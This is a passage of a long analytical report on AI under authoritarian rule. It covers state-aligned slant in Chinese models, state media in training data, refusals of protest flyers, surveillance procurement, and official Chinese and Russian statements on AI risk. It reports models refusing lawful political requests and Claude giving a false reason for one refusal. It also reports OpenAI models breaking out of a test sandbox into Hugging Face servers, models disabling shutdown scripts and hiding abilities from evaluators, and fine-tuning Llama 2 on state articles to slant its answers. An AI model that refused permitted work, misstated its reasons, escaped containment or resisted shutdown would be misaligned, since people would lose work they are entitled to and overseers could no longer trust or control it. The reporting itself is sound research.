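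A researcher who measured only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming more open. The rise in framing narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.083), but a two-sided rank test on four models cannot give a lower value. The larger problem is that the generations also differ in size, and the last one differs in basic design. Newer models may give the official account more often simply because they recognize more of the pictures. The finding also may not hold for other Chinese developers' models.

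If the change was deliberate, the rules may have motivated it, since they penalize both forbidden content and excessive refusal. But the current national standard took effect only after Alibaba had released the first three generations, so only earlier rules or the company's expectation of future ones could have influenced them.

All nine models, including the two Western ones, used state-aligned framing more often when questioned in Chinese than in English. Overall, it appeared in 16% of answers to Chinese questions and 6% of answers to English ones. The difference between Chinese and Western models is less certain. Yang and colleagues put the rates at 12.9% for Chinese models and 4.0% for Western ones, but the second judge found a much smaller ratio, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This difference appeared mainly on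 sensitive pictures, as one would expect if politics rather than general ability were the cause.

Three human experts labeled 200 of the answers and often disagreed about which were slanted. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

The slant seems to come mainly from what the models have learned from text. When the researchers named a person or event instead of showing a picture, state-aligned answers rose from about 10% to 36.5%, and a quarter of the answers were refusals. Even when shown only the silhouette of a well-known photograph of the 1989 hunger strike, the models gave a state-aligned answer in 9 of 54 trials. They never did so when shown silhouettes of a cat and a child.

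### Chinese state media in foreign training data

Chinese political controls can reach users abroad through Chinese models, as the use of Qwen in Russia illustrates. They can also reach people who have never used a Chinese model, because American companies train their models on text from the Chinese internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this second route in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026).

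About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. A good deal of what a model learns about Chinese politics from such a collection therefore comes from the state.

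Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training text, so the researchers tested commercial models for signs that it included state media. When given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models supplied the second half 3 to 10% of the time. This equaled or exceeded the rate for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The training text evidently contained the phrases, though they may have come from other publications that quoted state media.

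To test whether state-coordinated news changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 additional training on it. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in a Fortune report, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, that when asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 articles called China democratic and used the Party's own term, "people's democracy".

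This experiment is the best causal evidence in the field, because the researchers changed only the training text. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. However, the experiment may overstate the effect in practice, because articles concentrated at the end of training could influence a model more than the same articles scattered through a vast collection of text.

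Commercial models behaved as the experiment would predict. The researchers asked them the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, and human raters who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese-language answer more favorable in 75% of comparisons. According to the study's companion page, the difference grows with model size.

The pattern extends beyond China. In a comparison of 37 countries, models answered questions about a government more favorably in the country's main language than in English when the country had less press freedom. The language made little difference in countries with the freest press. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. State media may be only part of the reason, since people who fear their government also write about it more favorably, and models are trained on their writing too.

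Osmonbekov points out that none of this shows that Beijing set out to influence American chatbots. The state wrote its articles mostly for Chinese readers, and American companies collected them along with other text. But governments now know that such text can influence foreign models, which gives them a reason to publish more of it for that purpose. This influence is harder for readers to detect than ordinary propaganda because a chatbot presents the claim as its own neutral summary rather than under a state newspaper's name.

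One small study complicates the link between language and slant. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status. Several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek's chat model gave an acceptable answer to five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suspects that Chinese developers aim propaganda at foreigners. But the Chinese questions were written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and a simpler possible explanation is that this led the models to draw on Taiwanese sources. Ten questions, scored mainly by Ko, are too few to decide the matter.

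### Protest flyers about foreign leaders

Models made in democracies may also have absorbed other countries' restrictions on political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta provided the trust that funds the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, but had no part in the research.

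In March 2026, the researchers used an Australian internet address to ask each model, in English, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% about the freer ones.

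Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and all five for one criticizing the king of Thailand, but it produced every requested flyer criticizing Donald Trump and King Charles. Its refusal to criticize Xi included the claim that it could not criticize him "or any other political leader", which the Trump and King Charles flyers show was untrue. A model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

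Almost all the models that refused anything refused to produce flyers more often than limericks. This is the same distinction between organizing and opinion, here mostly in models from American companies. The models refused 41% of questions that asked for an opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, for both groups of countries.

Speech laws do not fully explain the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer about President Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him, but refused every one about the king of Cambodia. On average, models refused requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, more often than requests about one of the five restrictive countries. The models may have learned to treat the whole subject of Taiwan as sensitive because Beijing claims it as its territory.

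DeepSeek's models showed a more specific bias in favor of China's authorities. When they gave an opinion on whether users should protest against Chinese leaders or institutions, they always answered no. Yet DeepSeek-R1 answered favorably about Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time, compared with 84% for China's. If the model had learned to favor strong governments in general, it should have favored Turkey's too. The contrast is consistent with the prediction that controls protect a particular regime, although the Board did not establish how the models acquired this bias.

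The Oversight Board warns that people in Brisbane might be unable to get help with a lawful protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but its test did not quite cover that case. The request for a flyer began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so the user could reasonably be taken to be there and at risk of arrest. Responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned such risks. Repeating the test with a protest in Australia would show whether the models discourage protest only when the user could be in danger or apply the foreign restrictions even to protests elsewhere.

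xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for flyers or limericks about any country, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the freer countries and 30% about the restrictive ones. Both companies are American and no foreign censor approves their models, so the difference probably reflects how each company trained its model, whether or not it was intended.

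## How authoritarian governments use AI for surveillance

If theories of authoritarian rule are right, a government that restricts chatbots should still welcome AI that helps officials learn about citizens without helping citizens learn about one another. China is the obvious place to test this because its police had been buying facial recognition for years before ChatGPT appeared. But these purchases are hard to interpret, because police can use the same cameras to find both protesters and thieves.

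### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy*, the founding study of the subject, four economists examined whether autocracy and facial recognition strengthen each other (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). They started with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as boycott threats) in China from 2014 to 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province.

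Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centered on one city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Police would be unlikely to make such costly changes just for show.

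Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A booming city might have more protests and more money for technology. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way led to an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also hurt a local economy, but accounting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

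The next question was whether the technology worked. A simple comparison of prefectures with more and less police AI would mislead, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how strongly protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each place. With everything in standard deviations, the effect was roughly

0.92 − 0.23A,

where A is the amount of AI that the local police had already accumulated, relative to the average. One standard deviation more AI therefore weakened the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. AI and cameras together weakened it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, perhaps because nobody can watch all the footage.

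The evidence for this part of the study is weaker. Police forces do not acquire AI at random, and a force that buys a lot of it may also recruit informants or arrest organizers, either of which could reduce unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy more AI and are calmer. But the data come from news reports, so if a police force got better at keeping protests out of the news, it would appear to have prevented them. This problem is less likely, though still possible, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

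The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting, although very few did. The Chinese government therefore has an economic reason to buy surveillance AI as well as a political one. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

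### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international AI deals from 2008 to 2021. Chinese exporters made 250 of them and American exporters 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies.

| Importing countries | From all exporters | From China | From the United States |
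|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, partly because they are richer. After the researchers adjusted for economic size and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to import surveillance AI from any given country. The study's headline finding that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI" holds only in comparison with their imports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, which were lower.

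China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. Its foreign aid did not explain the difference, and American sales did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, while their imports of other advanced technology from China did not rise. Mature democracies did not react to unrest in this way.

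That timing is good evidence that some governments buy the technology to stay in power. It doesn't isolate the behavior of authoritarian governments, because the researchers grouped weak democracies with dictatorships. They also relied on announced deals, and companies may well keep their most embarrassing sales secret. They knew the price of only about 5% of the deals.

### What language models add

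Both studies deal with facial recognition, and their data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in a crowd, and language models to analyze what those people wrote beforehand. Since 2022, researchers have mostly documented where the Chinese authorities use language models, and much less is known about how this affects protest.

The fullest account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the work. The report draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, and concludes that AI now does much of China's online censorship. It scans posts, flags possible violations and deletes banned material within seconds.

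China's censorship rules have also created a market. Every platform must police its users, so Tencent and Baidu sell moderation systems to smaller companies that could not build their own. Tencent's system gives users risk scores and can check group chats in workplaces. Some platforms push a post down in the rankings instead of deleting it, and its author may never notice. Eefung, a smaller company with government clients, advertises a tool that it says makes producing public-opinion reports more than ten times as efficient.

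People still do the work that requires political judgment. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, companies sought reviewers who could interpret satire, coded language and shifting political priorities, usually offering 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $420 to $840) a month. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes to its developers, which may reduce the need for reviewers over time.

China's Interim Measures for chatbots cover only services offered to the public, so a police force can apparently run a language model internally without the political tests that a public chatbot must pass. Officials have a reason to use a less restricted model than citizens can, because a model has to be able to interpret forbidden speech in order to find it. Public chatbots can also give the authorities information about users, since providers must screen what users type.

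China's Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, held a study session on internet governance on 28 November 2025. According to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*, the session embraced AI as a tool for controlling the internet. The government's "AI+" program, quoted by Ryan and colleagues, similarly calls for using AI to strengthen the ability to "lead public opinion". Such statements are better evidence of what the leadership wants than purchases by a local police force.

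American AI companies occasionally receive requests for help with this work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned accounts whose users, apparently connected to Chinese government entities, wanted help planning surveillance, profiling individuals and researching critics. One asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people whom the authorities considered high-risk. The request doesn't show that the system was built, and the user may have been a contractor hoping to sell it.

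Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement was making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The status reports are more revealing than a tender because they describe work that officials said they had already done, although officials may exaggerate their successes to superiors.

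OpenAI can only report on the people it catches using its own products. Officials who use a Chinese model leave no trace that an American company could find. Some users try both. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language accounts whose operators used ChatGPT for phishing and malware campaigns and asked how DeepSeek could automate more of the work.

### Monitoring minority languages

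China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to make money from advanced models in their languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly to be effective for monitoring. The state is therefore paying for the research. In 2023, the Ministry of Education established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow online discussions, analyze their mood and give early warnings.

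The laboratory says that this is necessary for "national stability and ethnic unity", an unusually explicit statement of purpose for a surveillance project. It also proposes to collect posts from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure program, where some people speak the same languages. However, the website only describes plans, and a laboratory that depends on state funding has a reason to promise what the state wants.

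China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, adopted on 12 March 2026, has increased the demand for AI surveillance tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) describes the law as a turn from ethnic autonomy toward enforced assimilation. Article 31 includes a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity, and Article 52 directs local governments to strengthen early warning of major risks in ethnic affairs.

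*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026), an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that under China's Ethnic Unity Law, AI will police speech and also produce approved content and intelligence on people the state wants to watch. It will be trained on minority-language data that the state assembles. Lopez and Ottinger consider the policing of speech weaker than most observers assume. Models tested for the essay still wrote hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian.

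That test measured what a model was willing to write, which is different from how well police software recognizes forbidden speech. The state may also have better models than the public, since Lopez and Ottinger found signs of progress in the state's language research that had not reached commercial products. Still, the result suggests that the companies' safety training works less well in languages other than Chinese, and a platform that relies on the same commercial models would probably miss a lot of forbidden speech in Kazakh.

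### Police, prosecutors and courts

Chinese police forces quickly adopted DeepSeek, or at least announced that they had. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, and by February Hangzhou had connected the model to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from cameras, sensors and public agencies. The same month, police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek system could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features. A model installed within a few weeks is more likely to help officials search existing data than to predict a protest. Ryan and colleagues likewise describe the use of generative AI in these platforms as being at a relatively early stage.

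Chinese courts and prosecutors also use AI. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all Chinese courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said that AI would never decide cases. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using a language model from the company iFlyTek. Prosecutors in Shanghai have a system that recommends sentences. If it recommends prison, a prosecutor who prefers probation must explain why and submit an approval form.

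An older Shanghai system, called 206, helps officials decide whether to arrest or release suspects. Two academics with access to it found that it weighed more than 50 factors, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendation but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy, so a defense lawyer has little chance of finding an error.

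Most of this has no obvious connection to dissent. A system in Anhui province handles theft, assault, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, and reportedly cuts prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70%. Ryan and colleagues say that AI increases existing dangers in Chinese justice rather than creating new ones, because the Party already controls the police, prosecutors and courts. The Party may gain more from supervising its own officials. Software that records each time a prosecutor departs from a recommendation makes it easier for superiors to spot leniency toward any defendant, including a dissident.

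### A protester on the Moscow metro

Russian court records show how the police use facial recognition against protesters. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of this online, identified Glukhin and stopped him in the metro within days. A court fined him 20,000 rubles.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a protester, Nikolay Glukhin. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition to find him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that they had used it, since the government offered no other explanation of how officers had found him so quickly. He had protested alone and peacefully, so public safety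 is a poor explanation for the effort police made to find him.

In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported that facial recognition cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Russia also has strong facial recognition companies. Chinese and Russian companies held five of the top ten places in an American accuracy test cited by Beraja and colleagues.

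Russia fits the claim about restriction and surveillance less neatly than China does. Its police were using these cameras years before the government passed an AI law, and that law leaves foreign chatbots legal. A government can evidently adopt AI surveillance without first deciding that chatbots threaten it.

### The case for surveillance and what Chinese citizens think of it

Governments that buy these systems say the systems protect the public, and sometimes they do. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that Hangzhou's system recognized a fugitive in the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Baidu says it has cooperated with police in more than 100 criminal cases, and its tools focus on fraud and cybercrime. Chinese courts have large backlogs and too few trained lawyers, so software that drafts routine documents would be useful under any government.

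Terrorism is the main official justification for surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of most Uyghurs. In March 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, in southwestern China, and the authorities blamed separatists from Xinjiang. Such an attack could justify cameras in stations more easily than the police app that Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered in 2019, which marked people as suspicious for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbors. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the database behind the app wrongly classified some people as high-risk, while police had orders to follow it without question.

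Many Chinese citizens nevertheless say they accept facial recognition. In *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed internet users and found that 67% accepted it in China, compared with 50% in the United Kingdom, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. Some of the support is probably sincere, since people value quick payments and safe streets.

But people who fear the authorities may not tell a pollster what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick tested this in China by asking people how many items on a list they agreed with, so that no one had to state a view on any single item. Only some lists included support for the Communist Party, and the researchers could estimate the share of people who supported it from the difference between the average answers. Support was above 90% when they asked directly and between 50 and 70% with the lists. The study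 measured support for the Party, so the correction needed for surveys about facial recognition could be larger or smaller.

Public support also depends on what people know. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some Chinese students that the social credit system, a set of official programs that reward and punish behavior, could be used for repression. Those students supported the system less than others did. Telling students that it helped maintain social order did not raise support. A government that censors news about repression may therefore be creating some of the approval it cites.

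### Democracies buy it too, and China restricts some private uses

Democracies and authoritarian governments both buy surveillance AI. Police in London scan crowds for wanted people. Courts in Brazil have reportedly developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs, and American courts have used the COMPAS software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, despite evidence of racial disparities in its scores. Some uses in democracies are openly political. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

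People have better ways to challenge surveillance in a democracy. Edward Bridges, a resident of Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned his face, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used facial recognition unlawfully. The police had to change their procedures but could keep using the technology. Glukhin also won his case against Russia, but only in an international court whose judgments Russia no longer obeyed.

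China limits how companies use facial recognition. Rules in force since June 2025 bar businesses from making it the only way to verify identity if another method would do. They also ban facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. Organizations that store the face data of 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. These limits address a public complaint. In a 2019 survey by a Chinese newspaper's research center, 74% of respondents wanted the option of proving their identity another way.

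The rules suggest that the Chinese government does not welcome all surveillance. They fit the narrower prediction that it cares who holds the information, because they still permit cameras in public places where public security requires them. A shopping center may have to stop collecting faces while the police camera outside continues to do so. Concern for privacy could also explain the restrictions on companies, but that explanation would be more convincing if the police faced comparable limits.

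### What purchase records can show about intent

A contract can show who bought a system, when, and sometimes what the buyer wanted it to do, but it doesn't prove that anyone used the system. Some contracts are also missing from the public record, since agencies can keep sensitive ones secret. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* excludes contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

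Claims about what the technology can do need the same caution, because almost everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate. Companies want sales, and officials want to seem modern. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a roll-call system that supposedly detects anger in prisoners' faces, but a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion. Even an unreliable system can harm prisoners it wrongly labels as angry.

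Critics also exaggerate. Ryan and colleagues describe a satellite over the Hong Kong region as capable of "precise monitoring of individuals" because its sensors can distinguish details smaller than a meter. From above, a person would fill a few pixels at most in such an image. According to their report, a satellite in this kind of orbit passes over the same place at about the same time each day, which is useful for mapping construction but not for tracking a person's movements.

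Even a reliable record of a purchase does not establish why it was made. Beraja and colleagues call a police contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture's unrest was above the median in the previous quarter, and they acknowledge that they could not observe the motive. Their definition works reasonably well for thousands of contracts taken together, but it does not explain why a particular city bought a particular system, since a police chief might have planned the purchase long before a protest broke out.

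Government buyers occasionally state their motive in a tender. In 2021 Reuters reported on a tender from Henan province for a system that would use 3,000 facial recognition cameras to track "people of concern", including journalists and foreign students. The system would sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories by the risk officials thought they posed. Most tenders list only cameras, storage and software, and in those cases the best evidence of intent is a later record, such as a Russian court file, showing whom the police arrested and what that person had done.

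## What governments say about AI risk and what they have agreed to

Governments seldom state their motives in procurement notices, but officials explain their fears in speeches, articles and policy documents. They choose their words to suit the audience, such as subordinates, regulated companies or foreign governments, so the same government can describe the dangers of AI quite differently within a few days.

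### Chinese warnings from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission that dealt partly with AI. According to the official account, quoted in a news report republished by the Canadian privacy association FIPA, the meeting called for "dedicated efforts to safeguard political security" and, in the same sentence, for better security governance of internet data and AI. The commission may have seen AI as a danger to the Party's rule, but it could equally have been listing two separate tasks. It also wanted AI to be controllable, but did not specify who might lose control of it. The official account did not mention the risk of extinction from AI. On the same day, hundreds of scientists and technology executives, including the head of OpenAI, published a statement that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

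China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was more specific in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The committee warned of "cognitive warfare", in which people use AI-made content to interfere in another country's politics and social order. It also warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described the framework as guidance rather than binding law, though regulators can use it to assess companies.

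Xi told the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. Chinese state media already present content regulation as part of that control, although the phrase, taken literally, refers to AI that nobody can stop. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, illustrates the danger with biased algorithms, misused data and "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them. Under the heading of human control, it lists China's amended Cybersecurity Law and its special rules for deepfakes and generative AI, which include the ban on subversive content.

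An incident in the United States that month drew attention to the literal meaning. During a test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently in search of material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, Zhong Yan (2026) reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong argued that even if every sentence an AI produced were safe, the result of its actions might not be. If so, China's political tests for chatbots do not protect against this danger. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-driven policy, so the commentary was useful as propaganda too.

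Two texts from September show how much official priorities can differ. On 13 September the magazine of the CAC, the national internet regulator, published the article in which State Security Minister Chen Yixin called AI-spread rumor a direct threat to political security. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint on a financial website, gives Chen's six risks in this order:

1. harm to political security;
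2. more powerful cyberattacks;
3. theft and leaks of secrets;
4. foreign monopolies that hold back other countries' technology;
5. disruption of social governance;
6. a transformation of warfare.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. The closest is the fifth, where Chen mentioned opaque algorithms and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for automated decisions. Several of his worries are about foreign control. He complained that Chinese users were entering sensitive information into foreign AI products, and that other countries were using national security as a pretext for restricting technology exports.

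TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework the next day. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the guidance of the CAC, whose magazine had just published Chen's list. Yet the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement and could develop in ways that humans neither foresee nor control. While the 2024 version described a possible future, version 3.0 cites reported incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of tests into real systems.

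Version 3.0 still lists the older concerns, including attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

Qiushi published the starkest warning on 16 November, three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), described fake audio of political leaders, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing found it even more alarming that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that AI rapidly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion" might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay does not use the term "political security".

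Qing's proposals are much milder than this warning. Qing suggested that rival states start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because they cannot soon reach a full consensus. That may be realistic, but it would be a slow way to deal with a threat to human survival.

The table sorts the main passages by the four meanings of "uncontrolled AI".

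| Statement | What it warns about or calls for | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission, May 2023 | AI should be controllable | Not specified |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Interference in other countries through AI-made content | Forbidden content; foreign influence |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI might seize control from humans | Escape from human control |
| Xi, July 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Escape, although state media apply it to content too |
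| Chen, September 2026 | Hostile forces spread rumors and stir up confrontation | Forbidden content; foreign influence; possibly organizing |
| Chen, September 2026 | Users give sensitive data to foreign AI products | Foreign control |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Attackers make models produce illegal information | Forbidden content |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Models resist shutdown and deceive evaluators | Escape from human control |
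| Qing, November 2026 | Fake audio of political leaders | Forbidden content |
| Qing, November 2026 | AI might threaten human survival | Escape from human control |

Organizing is the one of the four that officials mention least. Chen came closest to mentioning it when he wrote about stirring up confrontation, but he blamed hostile forces and did not discuss citizens who ask a chatbot for help with a petition. The theory that rulers fear coordination above all therefore gets less support from these statements than from what Chinese chatbots refuse to do. Officials may not want to tell the public that AI could help it organize.

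### Russian statements

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he complained that Western models could ignore or "cancel" Russian culture and said it was unacceptable for foreign systems to have a monopoly in Russia. He made similar remarks in November 2026 about foreign values and a foreign off-switch. These statements concern foreign control and, to a lesser extent, the content of a model's answers.

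Russia has been wary of international limits on autonomous weapons, which could kill people directly if humans lost control of them. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue discussing such weapons, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The vote suggests that Russia values its freedom to develop these weapons more than a new agreement to control them. It does not prove that Russia is indifferent to the danger, because Russian diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

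### Whether officials treat political instability as the catastrophe

In 2005 Putin called the collapse of the Soviet Union the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century. He was not talking about AI, but a leader who holds that view has reason to worry about more than embarrassing answers from a technology that could bring down a government.

Chinese officials rank the danger less clearly. Chen put political security first and called the threat direct, but did not claim that AI-made rumors could bring down the Party. He put it first partly by convention, since his ministry exists to protect the political order and official doctrine routinely treats political security as fundamental. TC260, by contrast, referred to "catastrophic risks" and proposed research into common guidelines for handling them. Elsewhere it called for timely action against risks to people's rights, the public interest,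 national security, and human survival and development.

Qing compared the dangers most directly and treated loss of control as more alarming than fake audio of politicians. But the essay was about international governance, where asking foreigners to protect the Party would make little sense. The evidence therefore suggests that officials put political instability first when they discuss China's own security, and give human survival more prominence when they discuss risks shared by all countries. It does not show whether they would protect political stability or human survival if they had to choose.

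Concern about loss of control has grown since 2023, but the political concern remains. A Chinese company must show that its chatbot handles political content properly before the public can use it, while most of what officials have published about models that resist shutdown is advice. The 2025 standard for chatbots, published in April, dropped its predecessor's passage on long-term risks, but the second framework, published that September, gave loss of control more prominence.

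The omission may be innocent, because engineers can count a model's forbidden answers but nobody has a reliable test for whether the model will stay under control.

Governments can warn about AI without giving anything up, so their warnings are better evidence of what they want people to hear than of what they will do. Zhong's commentary required no sacrifice from Beijing because it blamed an American company. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government can accept the danger and reject that remedy, but its warnings would be more convincing if it gave up something valuable to reduce the risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been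 preparing for some of the same risks that worry American researchers. Mandatory shutdown tests, or a decision to delay a powerful Chinese model, would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than further commentary.

Official statements can still have effects. Once a Party journal has warned that AI could threaten human survival, Chinese researchers can probably discuss the subject more safely, and foreign negotiators can quote the warning back to Beijing.

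### The official case for content controls

Officials who defend content controls argue that order is a public good, that AI lets a few malicious people disrupt it cheaply, and that the state must act before the damage is done. They seldom describe the controls as protection for rulers. According to Qing, fake audio of leaders and altered historical footage stirred up public opinion in several countries during 2026. A correction may come too late if people have already acted on a rumor.

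The argument also rests on sovereignty and culture. Qing wrote that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries try to reconcile individual and public interests and put more weight on a fair chance to develop. On this view, each state should choose rules that suit its own conditions, and a foreign company should not decide through its chatbot what another country's citizens learn about their history. Chen's article, in Cowhig's translation, calls a better life for the people the ultimate goal of innovation and security its baseline.

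The collapse of the Soviet Union gives this argument some support. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, so a political breakdown can harm far more people than the rulers it removes. But the end of a regime is not always a disaster for its citizens. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, life expectancy soon rose after the communist governments fell.

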